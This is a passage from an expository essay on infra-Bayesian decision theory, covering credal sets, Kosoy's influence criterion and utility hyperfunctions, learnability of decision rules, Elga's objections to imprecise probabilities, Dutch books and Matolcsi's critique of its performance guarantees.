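In an online appendix, Siniscalchi proves that the problem is general. If there are finitely many states and every prior in the set gives each of them at least some fixed positive probability, larger sets can represent the same preference with some weight on the best case. The set can also be made as small as one likes by exaggerating the pessimism. For the coin with a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, the range can shrink to a tenth of its width (about 0.483 to 0.517) if each act is valued at ten times its lowest expectation over the new range minus nine times its expectation under a fair coin. A bet on heads is still worth 1/3. Similar constructions work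 for Bewley's preferences, so giving up completeness doesn't remove the ambiguity.

Siniscalchi's remedy is to look for plausible priors. A prior is plausible if the agent ranks some collection of acts by expected utility under that prior and no other. In the urn example, the agent ranks all acts that pay at least as much on blue as on green by the prior that gives green 1/2 and blue 1/6. It ranks the remaining acts by the prior with those two probabilities swapped. These are the only plausible priors, whichever representation one starts from. An agent that looks only at the best case over P has the same two plausible priors, so they don't depend on the agent's attitude to uncertainty. But we can't tell from them whether the agent considers an urn with ten green balls possible.

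Part of the problem disappears for infra-Bayesian agents because the duality theorem identifies a belief with the function h. Two representations that give every option the same value therefore count as one belief, and the agent's caution is part of that belief. A designer who specifies the credal set directly also doesn't have to infer it from choices.

The guarantee can fail if the set leaves out the true distribution. An agent with the set P values a bet on green at 1/6, but if the urn holds ten green balls, a distribution P excludes, the bet wins with probability 1/9. The agent can still satisfy all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, because they concern the coherence of its preferences.

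In *The von Neumann/Morgenstern Approach to Ambiguity*, Dumav and Stinchcombe (2013) make sets of distributions over consequences the objects of choice, so they don't have to infer the set. An infra-Bayesian belief function similarly assigns a set to each policy. They study continuous preferences that are also linear, meaning that the value of a mixture of two sets is the same mixture of their values. The mixture of beliefs about the two mints had this property. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is a special case, but so are rules that give weight to the best case. Even when the sets are known, deriving the worst-case rule from linearity and continuity requires a further assumption about the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

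Like this literature, infra-Bayesianism uses a credal set and the rule of maximising the lowest expectation over it, and it adds a theory of learning. Kosoy proves regret bounds by assuming that the true credal set is among the agent's hypotheses, which no axiom about the agent's preferences can guarantee.

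## Can the worst-case rule be derived from how a system chooses?

Gilboa and Schmeidler get the worst-case rule by assuming uncertainty aversion. Their other axioms fit equally well with an agent that looks only at the best case. In a 2025 post in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposed starting instead with what a system can choose without giving away influence over what happens, and then looking for the decision rules that lead to such choices.

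She asks because of concerns about AI safety. Powerful AI systems with the wrong goals are worrying largely because they would change the world greatly, so a description of influential systems should cover the dangerous ones, whether or not anyone would call them rational. She lists the proposal among her selection theorems. According to *Selection Theorems*, such a theorem need not mention selection, as long as it implies something about what agents are like, such as the form of their goals.

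### Leaving nothing to chance

Suppose a system can bring about any probability distribution over outcomes in some closed set D. Under Kosoy's criterion, it must not pick a distribution that is a lottery over other members of D. If it could bring about μ or ν but picks pμ + (1 − p)ν instead, that is equivalent to choosing between them by flipping a biased coin.

For example, suppose a switch has three settings, which turn on a light with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The middle setting has the same effect as tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two, so an influential system picks the 0.9 or the 0.1 setting. The criterion doesn't rank those two. Kosoy calls the criterion local because it gives only something like a partial order, not a measure of how much influence a system has.

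In geometric terms, the system picks an extreme point of the convex hull of D (the smallest convex set that contains D). An extreme point doesn't lie strictly between two other points of the hull.

We can connect this to expected utility by using Wald's argument to find utilities from given probabilities, instead of probabilities from given utilities. Expected utility is a weighted sum of the outcomes' probabilities, so a hyperplane that touches the hull gives a utility function. Its weights can have any sign, because we haven't assumed which outcomes are good. If D is finite, the hull has finitely many corners, and each corner has a hyperplane that touches the hull only there. So some utility function makes the system's choice the unique best one.

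### Extreme points and exposed points

If D is infinite, a system can pick an extreme point that isn't the unique best choice for any utility function. Such a point is extreme but not exposed. A point is exposed if some hyperplane touches the set only at that point. Kosoy's first version overlooked this, and a commenter, harfe, pointed it out.

A set shaped like a running track shows the difference. Suppose there are three outcomes, and let x and y be the probabilities of the first two. D is a square with corners at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), plus a half-disc of radius 0.1 on its left side and another on its right. The straight top of the track meets the right-hand bend at (0.4, 0.4). This point is extreme because any line segment in D that contains it ends there. But the only line through the point that doesn't cut into the track runs along the whole top straight. The only non-constant utility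 functions that make (0.4, 0.4) a best choice are those that give the first and third outcomes equal utility and the second a higher one, and they make every point of the straight equally good.

A small change to the utilities brings the best point close to the system's choice. If the three outcomes have utilities of 0.1, 1 and 0, the unique best point is about (0.410, 0.3995), just past the bend. Lowering the 0.1 towards zero moves the best point arbitrarily close to (0.4, 0.4). Kosoy's corrected claim is that there is always a sequence of utility functions, each with a unique best choice in D, whose best choices converge to the system's, so expected-utility maximisers can approximate the system to any precision.

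harfe suggested that one might instead keep uniqueness and give up the continuity axiom. On the track, a system that maximises y and uses x only to break ties picks exactly (0.4, 0.4). Van Camp and Seidenfeld, in *Exposing Some Points of Interest About Non-Exposed Points of Desirability*, describe similar preferences about a coin. Someone accepts every bet with a positive expected value for a fair coin, and also those with an expected value of zero that pay more on heads. It is as if the coin had an infinitesimal bias, and no real-valued probability captures it.

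They also find that extreme points that aren't exposed cause problems in the theory of imprecise probability. That theory represents an agent's beliefs by the gambles it would accept. These gambles can satisfy a continuity condition without corresponding to any set of probabilities. Van Camp and Seidenfeld show that this happens only when an extreme ray of gambles isn't exposed.

Kosoy accepted the correction, but thought one could still argue that a system at such a point isn't quite maximally influential. On the track, a system at (0.4, 0.4) is very close to leaving something to chance, because the nearby point (0.39, 0.4) is a lottery over other points of the straight.

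### Leaving nothing to ambiguity

Now suppose that each option leads to a credal set instead of a single distribution. The system can then give up influence to chance or to Knightian uncertainty. Kosoy first enlarges the set of options to include all their mixtures and unions, formed as for the two mints. The system's choice Θ* must then meet two conditions:

- If Θ* is a mixture of two sets in the enlarged collection, those two sets are identical.
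- No set in the enlarged collection lies strictly inside Θ*.

The second condition replaced a weaker one, which required only that if Θ* is the union of two sets in the collection, one of the two must contain the other. harfe gave a counterexample to Kosoy's original condition with two outcomes, 0 and 1. Let [a, b] be the credal set in which outcome 1 has a probability between a and b, and let the options be all the intervals [0, x] with x between 0 and 1. Any two of these are nested, so the original condition allowed a system to choose [0, 1], which leaves the outcome open, even though [0, 0] would guarantee outcome 0. No worst-case rule can make [0, 1] the unique best choice, because the lowest value over a set is never higher than the lowest value over a smaller set inside it. harfe suggested requiring Θ* to be minimal under inclusion, which only [0, 0] satisfies in this example, and Kosoy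 adopted the change.

### Three intervals

A system can meet both conditions without following the maximin rule for any utility function. Kosoy found an example in which the options are [0, 2/3], [1/3, 1] and [1/3, 2/3].

The criterion allows the third option, as she tentatively thought, and no other. The third interval lies inside each of the other two, so both fail the second condition. Every mixture or union of the options starts at 1/3 or lower and ends at 2/3 or higher, so none lies strictly inside [1/3, 2/3]. A mixture can equal [1/3, 2/3] only if every part is that interval.

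But no utility function makes [1/3, 2/3] the unique maximin choice. If outcome 1 has the higher utility, the worst case is the lower end of the interval, and [1/3, 2/3] ties with [1/3, 1]. If outcome 0 has the higher utility, the worst case is the upper end, and [1/3, 2/3] ties with [0, 2/3]. Taking a sequence of utility functions doesn't help, because [1/3, 2/3] ties with another interval under each of them.

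Averaging the worst cases for two opposite utility functions breaks the ties.

| Option | Worst case if outcome 1 is worth 1 | Worst case if outcome 0 is worth 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2/3] | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| [1/3, 1] | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| [1/3, 2/3] | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Averaging the utilities first would not work, because both outcomes would then be worth 1/2 and all three options would tie.

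We can also describe the average as an ordinary worst case with a hidden variable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the system wants outcome 1 if it lands heads and outcome 0 if it lands tails. Murphy sees the coin and then picks the worst distribution in the set. The system doesn't see the coin, so it does best to limit Murphy in both directions.

Kosoy calls such a rule a utility hyperfunction. It differs from the infrafunctions in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, which take the worst case over a set of utility functions. With the same two opposite utility functions, an infrafunction assigns a known probability p of outcome 1 the lower of p and 1 − p. It ranks a fair coin toss above either certain outcome, so it violates the influence criterion for ordinary distributions. The hyperfunction assigns every known probability the value 1/2.

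### The hyperfunction conjecture

Kosoy conjectures that hyperfunctions are enough in general. If Θ* meets both conditions, there should be a hidden variable y with some distribution ξ, and a convergent sequence of utility functions uₖ(y, x), such that for each k a unique option maximises

the average over y of min E_μ[uₖ(y, x)], with the minimum over all μ in the option's credal set,

and these options converge to Θ*.

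No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. However, when there are finitely many options and outcomes, the separating hyperplanes from Wald's proof are enough to prove the claim, and a single hyperfunction replaces the whole sequence.

Let Θ₁, …, Θₙ be the options other than Θ*, and write V_u(Θ) for the lowest expected value of u over Θ.

1. For each utility function u, list the margins V_u(Θ*) − V_u(Θᵢ) by which Θ* beats each rival. This gives a vector with n entries. Averaging over several utility functions averages their vectors, so the attainable averages form a convex set.

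2. If this set contains a vector with all its entries positive, the corresponding hyperfunction makes Θ* the unique best option, and the proof is finished.

3. If not, a hyperplane separates the set from the vectors with all entries positive. As in Wald's proof, its weights can't be negative, so we can scale them to sum to 1. Call them λ₁, …, λₙ. For every u, the weighted sum of the margins is then at most zero, so λ₁V_u(Θ₁) + … + λₙV_u(Θₙ) is at least V_u(Θ*).

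4. That sum is the value of the mixture of the rivals with weights λᵢ. The mixture's worst case is therefore at least as good as that of Θ* under every utility function, which is possible only if the mixture lies inside Θ*. By the second condition it equals Θ*, and by the first condition every rival with a positive weight does too. But the rivals are different from Θ*, so step 3 cannot arise.

The converse also holds for finitely many options. A choice that is uniquely best under some hyperfunction meets both conditions, because a set inside it would have a worst case at least as good, and the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts. With infinitely many options, a limit may be unavoidable, as in the running-track example, and the conjecture seems to be open there.

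In Kosoy's example, a maximin agent could still pick the right option by breaking a tie. Tie-breaking doesn't help when the options are [0, 0.1], [0.9, 1] and a fair coin toss, [0.5, 0.5]. A maximin agent that wants outcome 1 picks the second, and one that wants outcome 0 picks the first, so neither would pick the coin toss. But the coin toss meets both conditions, because any mixture that includes one of the other options is an interval with some width, which can't fit inside a single point. The hyperfunction from the table gives the coin toss 0.5 and each of the others 0.45.

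This is an odd result for a theory of influence. A system that could make either outcome at least 90% likely may choose a coin toss instead, to avoid a small amount of ambiguity. If the options were known probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the criterion would rule out 0.5 because an even lottery over the other two gives the same probability.

### Why influence excludes optimism

The criterion doesn't lead to plain maximin, but it does exclude rules that give weight to the best case. Kosoy argues that optimists tend to give up influence because they expect nature to decide in their favour. Agents can't remain influential if they give up their influence, so influential agents should be pessimistic.

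In the three-interval example, an optimist that wants outcome 1 picks [1/3, 1], because outcome 1 is certain in that interval's best case. An agent that gives any positive weight to the best case and the rest to the worst case makes the same choice, since [1/3, 1] and [1/3, 2/3] have the same lower end. Kosoy calls rules that weight the two cases this way mesomistic. Both agents leave open whether the probability of outcome 1 is above 2/3, though they could have settled it by picking [1/3, 2/3].

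Someone who wants outcome 1 might object that settling it would have been a mistake, because [1/3, 1] guarantees as much as [1/3, 2/3] and might turn out better. The criterion still rules out [1/3, 1], because it counts a narrower range as more influence regardless of the system's goal. This assumption plays much the same role as uncertainty aversion does for Gilboa and Schmeidler, so pessimism follows from the criterion only if one already accepts that a system should never leave to nature what it could settle itself.

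### Which rules can an agent learn with?

Kosoy also argues separately for maximin on the basis of learnability, which requires an agent's regret under each hypothesis to approach zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. She asks which other decision rules would let an infra-Bayesian agent learn.

Her set-up covers a broad range of rules. She picks a time step at random, with each step γ times as likely as the one before, and records the next k actions and observations. Under a given hypothesis, each policy produces a credal set of distributions over these records. A decision rule is any continuous function that scores these credal sets, and the agent picks the policy with the highest score. Maximin scores a set by its lowest expected reward. She measures regret in these scores.

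With maximin, an agent can learn the class of all finite environments that have imprecise rules and let it always get from any state to any other. Weaker conditions also suffice, such as always being able to force a return to the starting state. Mesomistic rules are learnable too. Any rule that never scores a set lower than one of its subsets also seems to be learnable. Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting because the agent can in effect assume that nature is cooperating.

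Under many other rules, the agent can't in general learn. Examples include rules that add the worst case for one reward function to the worst case for another, and rules that add a worst case to an arbitrary rule of the cooperative kind. Kosoy states these results without proofs.

Hyperfunctions are weighted sums of worst cases for different utility functions, so they fail in the first of these ways. The influence and learnability arguments therefore exclude different rules.

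| Rule | Fits the influence criterion | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for one utility function | yes, apart from ties | yes |
| Average of worst cases for several utility functions | yes | not in general |
| Weighted average of worst and best case | no | yes |
| Best case | no | apparently yes |

Of these four, only ordinary maximin passes both tests. Kosoy suspects that rules with learnability problems are also hard to compute with, and suggests that a definition of maximal influence under computational limits might lead to ordinary maximin.

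It is an open problem whether any learnable rules exist besides the mesomistic and cooperative ones. Any others could extend infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, maximin would have a new kind of justification, since as far as Kosoy knows, nobody has used learnability as an axiom in decision theory. Even then, learnability alone would not single out maximin, because it also allows the mesomistic rules.

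### Is the criterion empty?

The influence criterion has a serious problem when a system makes a long series of choices. Suppose the system chooses among policies, and an outcome is its full history of actions and observations. For any policy π, there is a utility function that adds 1/2 if the first action is the one π prescribes, 1/4 if the second is, and so on. Following π gives the maximum utility, and any policy that might act differently gives less on average. Every policy therefore meets the criterion, even one that acts at random-looking times for no purpose.

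(The same utility function partly answers a question that Kosoy raised in reply to harfe. She wondered whether extreme points that aren't exposed can occur at all in sequential problems with finitely many actions and observations. They can't if outcomes are full histories, because every policy is then the unique best one for some utility function.)

Applying the criterion to one choice at a time doesn't solve the problem, because nothing then requires a system's choices to serve a common goal. For example, a system that sets the light switch to 0.9 on Mondays and 0.1 on Tuesdays meets the criterion every day.

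Kosoy answers that a system which influences only its own outputs isn't truly influential, so the definition of an outcome has to change. Her simplest remedy is to count only observations as outcomes. When actions also counted, a system that always picks the middle setting of the light switch passed, because a utility function could reward picking that setting. Under the new definition it fails, because its observation is a lottery over what it would have seen at the other settings.

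A system that cares only about its next observation can still pass this test. Kosoy suggests excluding such systems by counting only late observations, or some statistic of them, such as how often the light is on in the long run.

Observations are still a poor guide to the world beyond the system. A system that covers its own camera strongly influences what it sees but has very little influence over anything else. To describe influence beyond a system's own observations, Kosoy turns to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she has since renamed Formal Computational Realism. In this theory, a hypothesis about the universe determines which programs are physically running in it. An outcome would then be the set of programs that run, and an influential system would be one that affects that set.

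These definitions select different systems, and the criterion doesn't determine which to use. The choice can also affect which hyperfunctions are available. The original version of physicalism required all utility functions to change in the same direction, if at all, as more programs run. A utility function and its opposite can both meet this requirement only if they are constant, so this ruled out an average over two opposite utility functions, like the one that solved the three-interval example. Kosoy later proposed a version without this restriction.

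## Should a rational agent judge options by their worst case?

The arguments from influence and learnability both favour caution, but to many people the maximin rule looks far too cautious to be rational.

### Pessimism

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin, so its credal set allows any chance of heads from 0 to 1. It can take a certain 0.01 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. The bet's worst-case expected value is 0, so the agent takes the 0.01, and would prefer even a certain millionth to the bet. Everyday decisions raise the same worry about judging options by their worst case. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't choose between options by how each would turn out if that happened.

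The coin example depends on an extreme credal set. If the agent rules out chances of heads below 2%, the bet is worth 0.02 and the agent takes it. A defender of the maximin rule can blame the set instead of the rule, since someone who has seen other coins has no reason to hold a set that wide. But neither the rule nor Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms determines which sets are reasonable, so the agent needs some other basis for choosing a set that avoids absurd caution.

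Kosoy answers that an infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over many hypotheses and applies the maximin rule only within each one. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and an agent that learns it will plan accordingly. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. The prior also helps before the agent learns anything. If the agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 1/2 to the hypothesis that sets no limits, the bet is worth 0.25. The bet is worth more than the certain 0.01 unless the second hypothesis has a probability of 98% or more.

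The prior gives less protection on branches to which the other hypotheses assign low probability. Suppose the same agent first watches ten tosses and gets a payoff of 1 unless they all land heads. If all ten land heads, it chooses between a certain 0.01 and a bet on the next toss. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, ten heads have a probability of 1/1024, so planning to bet is worth only about 0.0005 more than planning to take the 0.01. Under the hypothesis without limits, ten heads are the worst case, so planning to take the 0.01 is worth 0.01 more than planning to bet. The agent takes the 0.01. If the other branches paid 0 instead of 1, the second hypothesis would give both plans a value of 0, and the agent would bet. A hypothesis without limits can therefore still cause the absurd choice, depending on the payoffs on other branches.

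Kosoy argues that an agent with limited computing power can't judge options by their average case without making a false assumption. Solomonoff induction assumes that the world is simple, and a version that a real machine could run would also have to assume that the world is easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only the weaker assumption that the world has some simple, easily computed regularities that it can exploit. A critic can answer that if the truth may lie outside all of the agent's hypotheses, the agent doesn't know the worst case either. Coarse hypotheses make it less likely that the truth lies outside them, but they don't rule it out.

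### When the agent's actions hardly matter

As explained earlier, a hypothesis that predicts the same disaster whatever the agent does doesn't affect the agent's choice when it is part of a mixture. Neither does a hypothesis that predicts the same bliss whatever the agent does. An agent that is 95% sure of unavoidable doom therefore chooses as if only the hypotheses in the other 5% were possible.

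A likely disaster that leaves small differences between actions is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example, playing a profitable game was better than saying goodbye to friends by 0.6 if life went on, and worse by 0.01 if a meteor struck. Saying goodbye is the better choice only if the meteor's probability is above 0.6/0.61, or about 98.4%. A classical agent has the same threshold, so the maximin rule doesn't cause this choice.

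If the agent has only an upper limit for the meteor's probability, not a single value, it evaluates both options at that limit, because the meteor makes both worse. It therefore plays the game as long as the limit is below 98.4%. The agent takes some small precautions at much lower limits. If phoning one's parents lowers utility by 0.001 on a normal day and raises it by 0.01 on the last one, the agent calls whenever the limit is above about 9%, even if the true probability is close to zero. This much caution seems tolerable.

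One could also leave the meteor out of the utility function and value only the winnings from the game. The agent then doesn't have to think about every possible disaster. But if the ignored possibility can only make things worse, ignoring it is optimistic, and the agent would never make the phone call.

### Elga's bets

Caution can also make an agent pass up a certain gain. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think this evidence calls for a range of probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste, perhaps from 10% to 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent always has a precise probability, because there is no acceptable rule for how an agent with a range should bet.

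His argument uses two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 otherwise. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. If the event's probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the first bet has a worst-case expected value of −$5 and the second −$7.50, so an agent that judges each bet separately refuses both.

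The range can be much narrower. Suppose the event has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. One ticket pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and each costs 0.45.

| Policy | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| buy the first only | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| buy the second only | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
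| buy both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Elga's main premise is that a rational agent who knows about both offers in advance, cares only about money and doesn't change its opinion between them will accept at least one. He doesn't require it to accept both, because an agent confident about the event may expect to make more money from one bet than from both.

An infra-Bayesian agent that foresees both offers satisfies this premise because it compares whole policies, and buying both tickets has the highest worst-case value. It doesn't have to bind itself to the plan, because once it holds the first ticket, buying the second raises its worst-case value from −0.05 to 0.10. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit an agent to refuse both bets, but it permits this only if the agent values the bets one at a time. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich also defend the rule of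 maximising the lowest expected utility against Elga's objection.

Elga anticipates the reply that Sally should act on a plan. Suppose she cares only about money and has refused the first bet. Under such a rule, she may have to accept the second bet, even though she could refuse it if nobody had offered her the first. Elga objects that Sally's beliefs and the consequences of her choice are the same in both cases, so rationality can't require different things of her.

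The maximin rule avoids this problem here. If Sally has refused the first ticket, the second is worth −0.05 to her, as it would be on its own, so she refuses it. Her mistake was to refuse the first. If she has bought the first, she should buy the second too, but she then already holds a ticket, so her choice has different consequences than it would if she had refused the first.

Elga's objection is stronger in the coin game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, where the infra-Bayesian agent's answer after heads depends on the reward it would have received after tails. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. He acknowledges that defenders of resolute choice disagree, because they think people who keep their plans do better at satisfying their desires. A defence of the infra-Bayesian agent needs some argument of this kind.

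Elga also rejects the idea that an agent might narrow its range each time it acts, so that its later choices fit its earlier ones. Someone who put on a rain poncho would then have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence about the weather. A similar complaint applies to Hanany and Klibanoff's update, because the distributions the agent discards depend partly on its plan.

### Exact prices and imprecise evidence

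Elga has a separate objection to rules that turn a range into exact betting odds. The midpoint rule, for example, treats a range from 10% to 80% as a probability of 45%, so it values a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, it would be strange for it to fix a price to the penny. (Elga first wrote that such rules make agents bet just as if they had precise probabilities. In a list of corrections, Elga accepts Moss's counterexample, an agent that follows the midpoint rule but whose bets match no precise probability.)

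The maximin rule also fixes exact prices. With the same range, the agent will pay up to $10 for the ticket and will sell it for no less than $80. The gap reflects the agent's uncertainty, but each price is as precise as any probability. Someone who adopts a range because the evidence seems vague should find this precision uncomfortable.

Infra-Bayesian agents have a different reason for using sets, which is that the world is too big for them to model. Elga sets aside limits on computing power, and he notes that his arguments don't count against Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory if it describes agents that aren't ideally rational. So one can accept his conclusion about perfect rationality and still use credal sets for every agent anyone could build. But such an agent still loses money if it refuses both tickets, so it needs to plan.

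Other philosophers reject Elga's conclusion even for ideal agents. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also disputes his argument. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids the argument by treating an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the boundary between bald and not bald. One could then say that refusing both bets is wrong however one settles the vagueness, even though the choice of which single bet looks good depends on how one does so. This defence doesn't apply to infra-Bayesianism, because the agent's belief there is a definite set.

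### When the second offer is a surprise

Planning restores the gain only if the agent takes the second offer into account when it decides about the first. Suppose it expects the second offer with probability q, whether or not the event is going to happen. If it buys the first ticket and will buy the second when it can, its worst-case expected value is

0.10q − 0.05(1 − q).

This is positive when q is above 1/3. An agent that doesn't assign a probability to the second offer has to allow for the case where it never comes, so the agent refuses the first ticket. If the second offer does come, the agent refuses that too and ends up with nothing.

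Elga's premise doesn't apply to this agent, because it assumes that the agent knew about both offers. But the agent still misses a certain gain of 0.10, which a classical agent with a probability of 0.5 gets by buying both tickets, without any foresight. A classical agent with a probability of 0.42 buys only the second ticket, and loses 0.45 if the event happens. A precise probability therefore ensures that an agent buys at least one ticket, but doesn't ensure a certain gain.

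An infra-Bayesian agent can learn that somebody keeps making offers in pairs if one of its hypotheses describes this pattern. It then buys the first ticket of each pair. But if an unexpected second offer comes only once, the agent has no repeated pattern to learn from.

### Other rules for the same beliefs

An agent with a set of priors can use decision rules other than maximin. Suppose again that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the agent can pick one of four options. Its expected regret under a prior is the expected payoff of the best option under that prior minus the expected payoff of the option it chose.

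| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

- **Maximin** picks C, which has the highest value in the column of lowest expected payoffs.
- **Hurwicz's rule** gives the worst case a weight α and the best case the rest. A is then worth 0.6 − 0.2α, so the rule picks A unless α is at least 0.9.
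- **Minimax regret** also picks A, whose largest expected regret is only 0.08.
- **E-admissibility**, the core of Isaac Levi's theory, permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. It permits A, which is best when the chance of heads is at least 4/9, and B, which is best when it is at most 4/9.
- **Maximality** excludes an option only if some other single option is better under every prior. It permits A, B and C, and excludes D because A is always worth at least 0.40.

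So maximin picks an option that isn't best under any prior in the agent's own set, which Levi would count as irrational. The conflict goes away if the agent can randomise without the environment observing it. Choosing A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9 gives an expected payoff of about 0.444 in both states, which is better than C's. In general, when an agent can mix its options freely, some prior in its credal set makes its maximin choice optimal, for much the same reason that Wald's minimax policies are optimal under a least favourable prior. Infra-Bayesian agents don't assume that their randomisation is unobserved, so the conflict can remain for them.

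The rules also differ on the two tickets. A Hurwicz agent that judges each ticket separately values it at 0.6 − 0.2α. If α is below 0.75, it buys both at 0.45 each and collects the certain gain without planning. If α is above 0.75, the agent is too pessimistic to buy them and misses that gain. But if α is below 0.25, it is optimistic enough to buy both even at 0.55 each, paying 1.10 for a certain return of 1.

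If the agent considers each ticket separately, E-admissibility and maximality permit it to buy or refuse either one, so it may refuse both. Elga reports that Levi knew this and accepted it. Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate choices. If the agent applies either rule to whole policies instead, it can't refuse both, because buying both is better under every prior.

Each of these rules has drawbacks. E-admissibility and maximality often leave several options open, so a machine that follows either one needs a further rule to choose among them. Minimax regret can reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Hurwicz's rule fits the choices of Ellsberg's typical subjects poorly unless it gives the worst case more weight than the best, and it fails Kosoy's influence criterion. Maximin always produces a ranking and a guarantee, but following it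 in this example means giving up a chance at 0.60 to raise the lowest expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.42.

### What Dutch books and dominance prove

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. A well-known theorem shows that an agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book if its betting prices violate the laws of probability. Suppose an agent sells a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if an event happens, and another for 0.4 that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone can buy both for 0.8 and collect 1 either way.

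This argument assumes that the agent has one price for each ticket, at which it will either buy or sell. A maximin agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 buys either ticket at 0.4 but sells only at 0.6, so the trick doesn't work. In fact, no collection of bets can trap an agent with a credal set, even if it judges each bet separately. For any two bets f and g,

h(f) + h(g) ≤ h(f + g),

since the distribution that is worst for the pair needn't be worst for either bet alone. If each bet has a positive worst-case value, the whole collection does too, and it can't be a certain loss. Elga's argument avoids this reply because he looks at certain gains that the agent refuses.

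The complete class theorem doesn't exclude the maximin rule either, although the rule can allow a dominated choice when options tie. If the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, a free ticket that pays on heads has a worst-case expected value of 0, the same as no ticket, so the rule lets the agent turn it down even though that choice is dominated. As with full-support priors in the classical theory, this can't happen if there are finitely many states and every distribution in the credal set gives each of them a positive probability.

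Anthony DiGiovanni argues that theorems of this kind constrain beliefs only weakly, since absurd beliefs can easily meet their conditions. Someone who is almost certain that the sun won't rise tomorrow can have betting prices that obey the laws of probability, and can choose policies that no other policy dominates. The theorems exclude certain combinations of choices, but they don't establish which probabilities fit the evidence, or that a good reasoner must have precise ones.

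Defenders of classical Bayesianism go further, arguing that any method of reasoning that inherently produces Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge. They also argue that if every undominated rule is Bayesian, any non-Bayesian rule must go wrong in at least one case. They add that beliefs have to guide action, which is easy with probabilities and hard with many alternatives.

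This complaint is fair against methods that lead to dominated choices or give no advice about action. But many terrible policies are undominated, so being undominated is a weak recommendation. Minimax rules can also select undominated policies, and they provide a guarantee and specify what the agent should do. The theorems therefore support planning ahead and avoiding dominated policies, which an infra-Bayesian agent can do. Deriving a single precise prior requires a further premise, such as willingness to take either side of every bet or the full independence axiom.

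The dispute matters to people who want to do as much good as possible. Vasco Grilo (2026), in the post *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, agrees with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other. That argument assumes both imprecise probabilities and a decision rule that leaves options unranked, as maximality does when the better of two actions depends on the prior. A maximin agent with the same probabilities would still rank the actions, though an altruist might find its reasons too pessimistic.

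### How much do the guarantees cover?

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism, published a mostly critical assessment of it in 2023. He accepts that it improves on classical learning theory when none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but finds its guarantees weak. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he uses policies with a hidden flaw to explain the problem.

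Suppose each observation is 0 or 1, and the agent incurs a loss of 1 whenever it observes a 1. Touching a hot stove adds a loss of 0.4 and doesn't affect the observations. A flawed policy touches the stove as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and stops for good when the pattern breaks. A classical agent might consider only hypotheses on which each observation is an independent random draw. The pattern soon breaks under all of these hypotheses, so the flawed policy has low regret under them. But if the real environment alternates, an agent following this policy touches the stove forever.

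Credal sets don't automatically remove the flaw. Under the hypothesis that anything can happen, the flawed policy's worst case is a 1 in every round, which is a loss of 1 per round. The alternating pattern gives a loss of only 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 per round. The flawed policy therefore has the same worst-case value as a policy that never touches the stove, and its regret is zero.

Partly accurate hypotheses do help, as Matolcsi shows with a less regular pattern. Suppose the observation in round n is 1 if n is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and 0 otherwise. No hypothesis with finitely many states describes this sequence, but the simple hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 is true of it. Under that hypothesis, an agent that never touches the stove loses at most 2/3 per round on average, while an agent that touches it whenever it sees the square-free pattern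 can lose about 0.61 + 0.4 = 1.01. The second agent's regret is high, so an agent that learns the hypothesis can't have this flaw, though a classical learner with finite-state hypotheses could.

The agent loses this protection if things go much better than any of its hypotheses guarantee. In Matolcsi's story, an agent has learned that the stove burns its hand. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, which none of its hypotheses explains. The regret bound limits only the agent's total loss, so the agent can touch the stove again, offset the loss with its good luck, and still meet the bound.

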